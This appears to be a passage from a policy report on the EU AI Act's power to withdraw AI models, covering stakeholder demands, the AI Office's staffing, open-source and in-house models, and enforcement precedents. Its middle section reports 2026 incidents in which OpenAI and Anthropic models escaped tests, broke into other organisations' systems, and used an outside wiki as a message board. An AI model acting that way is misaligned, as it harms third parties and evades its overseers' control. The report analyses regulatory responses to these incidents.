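Digital rights and consumer groups have paid more attention to the people AI harms. In November 2021 more than a hundred organisations, led by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), criticised the Commission's proposal for giving those people no rights of their own. They asked for a right to complain to a national authority or go to court, and for public-interest groups to have the right to act on people's behalf. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also wanted consumers to be able to sue together. These demands were about starting a case and getting redress, but they also matter for withdrawal, because a regulator that can ignore complaints may never open the evaluation that leads to a withdrawal.

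Parliament took up most of this. Its 2023 text required authorities to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case. Complainants could go to court if the authority did not handle the complaint or told them nothing for three months. The text also added the Act to the EU's law on collective consumer lawsuits and extended whistleblower protection to people who report breaches.

The final Act kept the lawsuits and the whistleblower protection but dropped the right to sue a regulator that fails to respond to a complaint. Its article on complaints follows the governments' wording, which only requires authorities to take complaints into account and handle them under their usual procedures. Someone whose complaint is ignored has to rely on national law. The governments' wording is wider than Parliament's in one respect, because it lets organisations complain in their own name,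 while Parliament's covered people complaining about a system that related to them.

The Commission has since reportedly opened three channels of its own. The first lets anybody report a suspected breach within the AI Office's exclusive remit. The second lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain if they think its provider has broken the rules, for example on documentation or copyright. The third is a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers. None of these channels obliges the Commission to seek a withdrawal.

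The other demand is for independent oversight. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities objected that the proposal gave the Commission a leading role on the planned AI board, which they argued should be free of political influence. Parliament went further in 2023 and proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Spain's compromise put the office inside the Commission instead, to make the best use of resources.

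That choice matters more now that the Office can order a chatbot off the market, because the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest model companies are based. A company could suspect a political motive if the Office ordered a withdrawal, as could a consumer group if it refused to act. The governments' February text on the Omnibus would also have let the Commission assess some of these systems before they go on sale, so withdrawing one later would have meant admitting that its own assessment had missed something.

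### What companies have asked for

Businesses have said far more about the Act's duties than about the authorities' power of withdrawal, and none of the statements below addresses that power. BusinessEurope (2022), the employers' federation, responded to the governments' position by praising the changes to the definition of AI and the classification of high-risk systems, but it was "gravely troubled" that the Act would limit Europe's use of AI. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but he took this back within days. The following month, more than 150 executives warned in an open letter that Parliament's rules for foundation models would drive innovative companies out of Europe.

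Industry's largest effect on withdrawal has been indirect. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They wanted legal certainty, because the technical standards on how to comply were late. The Commission then proposed to tie the high-risk duties to the arrival of those standards and other guidance, with a final deadline. Member state governments preferred fixed dates, arguing that both the standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. The fixed dates were adopted, so until December 2027 national regulators cannot order a system off the market for breaching the high-risk duties, which would have been their most common ground for doing so.

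Companies also worry about trade secrets. The 2021 proposal let authorities see a high-risk system's source code whenever they needed it to check compliance. The governments allowed this only after tests and documents had proved insufficient, and the final Act does the same. Parliament wanted to give authorities access to the trained model and its parameters instead, also as a last resort, and to make them delete everything once the investigation was over. The companies' argument is strongest for model weights, because a leak cannot be undone and could give a rival the product of a very expensive training run.

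The consultation on the Commission's implementing regulation ran from 12 March to 9 April 2026. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) highlighted the draft's broad powers of access and "tightly structured defence rights", and suggested that model providers consider submitting feedback. The business association AI & Partners did so, but its objection was to the terms of access. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows that the draft already included the power to order interim bans on models, which is the clause closest to withdrawal. The final text kept that clause unchanged and gave providers an extra week to answer preliminary findings.

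Anthropic has argued for a similar power under California law. In a letter of 15 October 2026, it said the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*.

The best industry argument against a withdrawal may be the harm to other businesses. A bank or hospital that has built its software on a model would lose the model through no fault of its own. The Act gives the model's provider, but not these customers, a right to be heard, and Article 93 does not require a transition period. The Commission would still have to show that the measure was "necessary and appropriate", and harm to customers is an obvious reason to prefer a milder one, such as restricting only the dangerous function. But this argument favours the largest providers, since the model with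 the most customers would be the hardest to withdraw.

### Open-source developers

Open-source developers publish their models or code for others to download, change and reuse. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and several other organisations published a joint paper on Parliament's draft. They feared that duties designed for large companies would fall on volunteers, researchers and small labs. They asked lawmakers to confirm that sharing components in a public repository would not by itself bring developers under the Act, and to keep the duties for foundation models proportionate. None of their requests concerned withdrawal.

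Supporters of an exemption for open-source models got part of what they wanted. In a November 2023 note, Spain asked the other governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The final Act exempts these models from most documentation duties, though their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover Article 93, so the Commission could in principle request the withdrawal of any open model.

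The hardest part for a small lab could be answering the Commission in time. It might have as little as ten working days, and it would not have a legal department like Google's or OpenAI's. Hugging Face and Mistral both distribute open models and signed the Paris Call, which promises shutdown mechanisms, but neither company can switch off copies that others have already downloaded.

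## Where they disagree and what the first cases show

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not asked any company to withdraw a model. It had demanded information from more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents during their own tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's powers cover such tests. There is also doubt about whether the AI Office has enough staff for a withdrawal case, and about how much a withdrawal would achieve.

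### From the summer breaches to the planned investigations

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship, and an internal research model. OpenAI identified the research model as the main driver of the intrusion (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). On 31 July, Anthropic said its own models had hacked three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*).

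The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Commission's powers over models took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received a request. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

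More incidents became public in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said two days later that it had received an incident report. On 11 September researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. The same day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Regnier didn't say that the Commission planned to use these powers against anyone.

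On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She named no companies. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

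Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and the Commission's answer that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can request a withdrawal without formal proceedings, so opening an investigation would not in itself be a step towards a withdrawal.

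The sources differ on when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests for information. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) names both among the August recipients, while Bloomberg dates their requests to October. The Commission published no list of recipients, and in September it would not say whether either company had received a formal request. Agence Europe reported that the August letters went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were already in such talks. The Commission most likely sent two rounds of requests: a general one on 24 August, which may or may not have included the two companies, and a later one about the summer incidents, which had reached both by mid-October.

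### Models still in testing

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He relies on the exemption in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Küsters similarly thinks, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties.

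The Commission accepts part of this. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official's example was the Hugging Face breach, which also affected customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

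The comparison makes sense as policy but has little support in the Act's text. A provider's duties for a model begin when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A model that breaks out of a test can do damage in the EU without anyone having supplied it there. Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape doesn't fit the Act's definition of this, which is trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data.

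The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption covers only activity before a model goes on the market. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time of the test, OpenAI had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and a badly contained test could breach that duty. The Code of Practice extends such measures over a model's whole life, including its development (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Bloomberg's sources seem to have meant something similar when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

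This argument does not cover the unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies only once a model is on the market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If an unreleased model carried out the next breach alone, the Commission would have to rely on its laboratory-escape theory.

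### Models that companies use only in-house

A company may also use a model without selling it, for example to write code or help design the next model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover such models.

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out how that could work. Under the Act, a provider puts an AI system into service when it first supplies the system to someone else or for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a model should count as being on the market when its provider builds it into such a system. An internal model usually needs tools, permissions and connections to other software to be useful, and these make it part of a system. If staff in an EU office use an in-house coding agent, the model behind it could therefore come under the Act.

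Recital 97 also has an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes from this that the Act generally does not apply to internal models. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exception is not available for models with systemic risk, which are the ones regulators worry about most. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's later guidelines also list some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market.

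A company could instead try to claim the exemption in Article 2(6), which covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that speeding up the development of commercial models should not qualify, because that is research for a product. To distinguish the two kinds of research, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. A small model that researchers train to study deception would pass a comparable test. But Pistillo concedes that size may be a poor guide, since some pure science, such as that at the particle physics laboratory CERN, is done on an enormous scale.

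The in-house argument is stronger than the laboratory-escape theory because it rests on the Act's definitions, though it also relies heavily on a recital, which cannot override the articles. Pistillo considers testing before any internal use to be outside the Act, so the argument would cover OpenAI's research model only if the company was also using it for ordinary work in the EU. The companies' replies to the Commission may show whether it was. A court would still have to rule on the law, unless the legislators amend the Act first. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, avoids the problem by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

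Even if the Commission won this dispute, withdrawal would achieve very little against a model with no customers, because the company could keep running it in a laboratory in California. A request to improve containment or security would be more useful, but it also depends on the Act covering the model. Withdrawal could matter later if the company released the model or a closely related one. That can happen quickly. Axios reports that one of the internal models in OpenAI's tests came from the same family as Astra, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing GPT-6 Astra. The Commission could not withdraw the company's other models as a punishment, because a withdrawal has to be necessary to deal with a problem in the model concerned.

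### Whether the AI Office can build a case

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives slightly different figures from a Commission official: 145 staff in the whole AI Office, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. A withdrawal case would need both lawyers and technical staff, so the Office could draw on about 70 people at most. The same staff also have to read the replies from more than 30 companies and, since July, supervise chatbots such as ChatGPT.

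The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. McNeil says the expansion is already under way, but Soares reports that it still depends on the 2027 EU budget. Even with every post filled, the two teams would have 110 people. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act called in European Business Review for more than 200 people in two of the Office's units.

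The AI Office faces obstacles in hiring as well as funding. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring is so slow that some candidates take other jobs while they wait.

The Office may still be able to act despite these numbers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. The Office can also hire outside experts, although Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess such models. It could probably handle one well-prepared case against one model, but handling several at once, each with a large company asking the EU courts to suspend the measure, would be much harder.

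The Digital Services Act gives some idea of how quickly the Commission is likely to enforce the AI Act. Its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026, it will have moved about as fast. But none of the early platform cases led to a fine within a year, and the first fine, €120 million against X, came only in December 2025. The team that brought those cases was larger than the one enforcing the AI Act and had experience from competition law.

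A different platform case came closer to a withdrawal and moved much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it within days, and in August the Commission accepted a binding promise from TikTok to keep it out of the EU. The AI Office could aim for a similar result through commitments, but it would have less leverage. Its power to impose interim measures on models is legally doubtful, and a company would give up a flagship model far less readily than a rewards programme.

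The first full evaluation of a model will be a better test of the Office's capacity than its requests for information, because companies do most of the work in answering those requests.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A withdrawal works best against a model that runs only on its provider's servers. Italy showed this in March 2023, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected to, among other things, the collection of personal data for training and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to their data being used in training.

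Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, remained available during the block, and some people got round the block itself. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data on more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass blocks rose, as did the use of Tor, which hides a user's location.

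In January 2025 the Garante issued an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The company had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. But the company had published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that let anyone use and modify them, and Microsoft was already offering R1 on its own cloud service. The order was not aimed at those copies and could not have removed them. The Garante was concerned about personal data going to DeepSeek, and someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends the company no data.

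Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that the EU has little means of enforcing its rules on open-source AI and that developers outside Europe face no meaningful consequences for ignoring them. This is largely right about withdrawing a model once many people have copied its weights, although national authorities could still act against individual apps that broke the Act. The best time to stop a dangerous open model is therefore before its release, but the Commission's authority over it is most doubtful then.

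### The cost to European users

The US restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 show how suddenly European companies can lose a hosted model. To comply with an order restricting access by foreign nationals, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. European customers lost access even though no European authority had found anything wrong. They regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

An EU withdrawal would probably be narrower. Companies can block users by country, as OpenAI did in Italy, far more easily than by nationality, so the model could stay on sale in the rest of the world. This would limit the disruption but also the benefit. For example, criminals outside the EU could still use the model for cyberattacks on European hospitals. The withdrawal would help mainly by putting pressure on the provider to fix the model. Both OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026 made changes before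 they restored access, which suggests that pressure can work on companies that want to return.

None of the three cases shows how disruptive a long withdrawal would be. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy acted, and few businesses depended on it. The developers recovered quickly, perhaps partly because they had tools that let them keep using it. By 2026 many companies had built products around a particular model, and replacing one can mean rewriting instructions, repeating safety tests and renegotiating contracts. The US episode was too short to show what happens when a model is unavailable for a year.

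Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to plan for one. The advice is that developers design their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting, and that managers test a fallback, either from a second provider or on their own servers. If many companies did this, the Commission could withdraw a model with much less disruption to its users. The advice also gives companies a reason to prefer open models they can run themselves, and those are the models the Commission is least able to withdraw.
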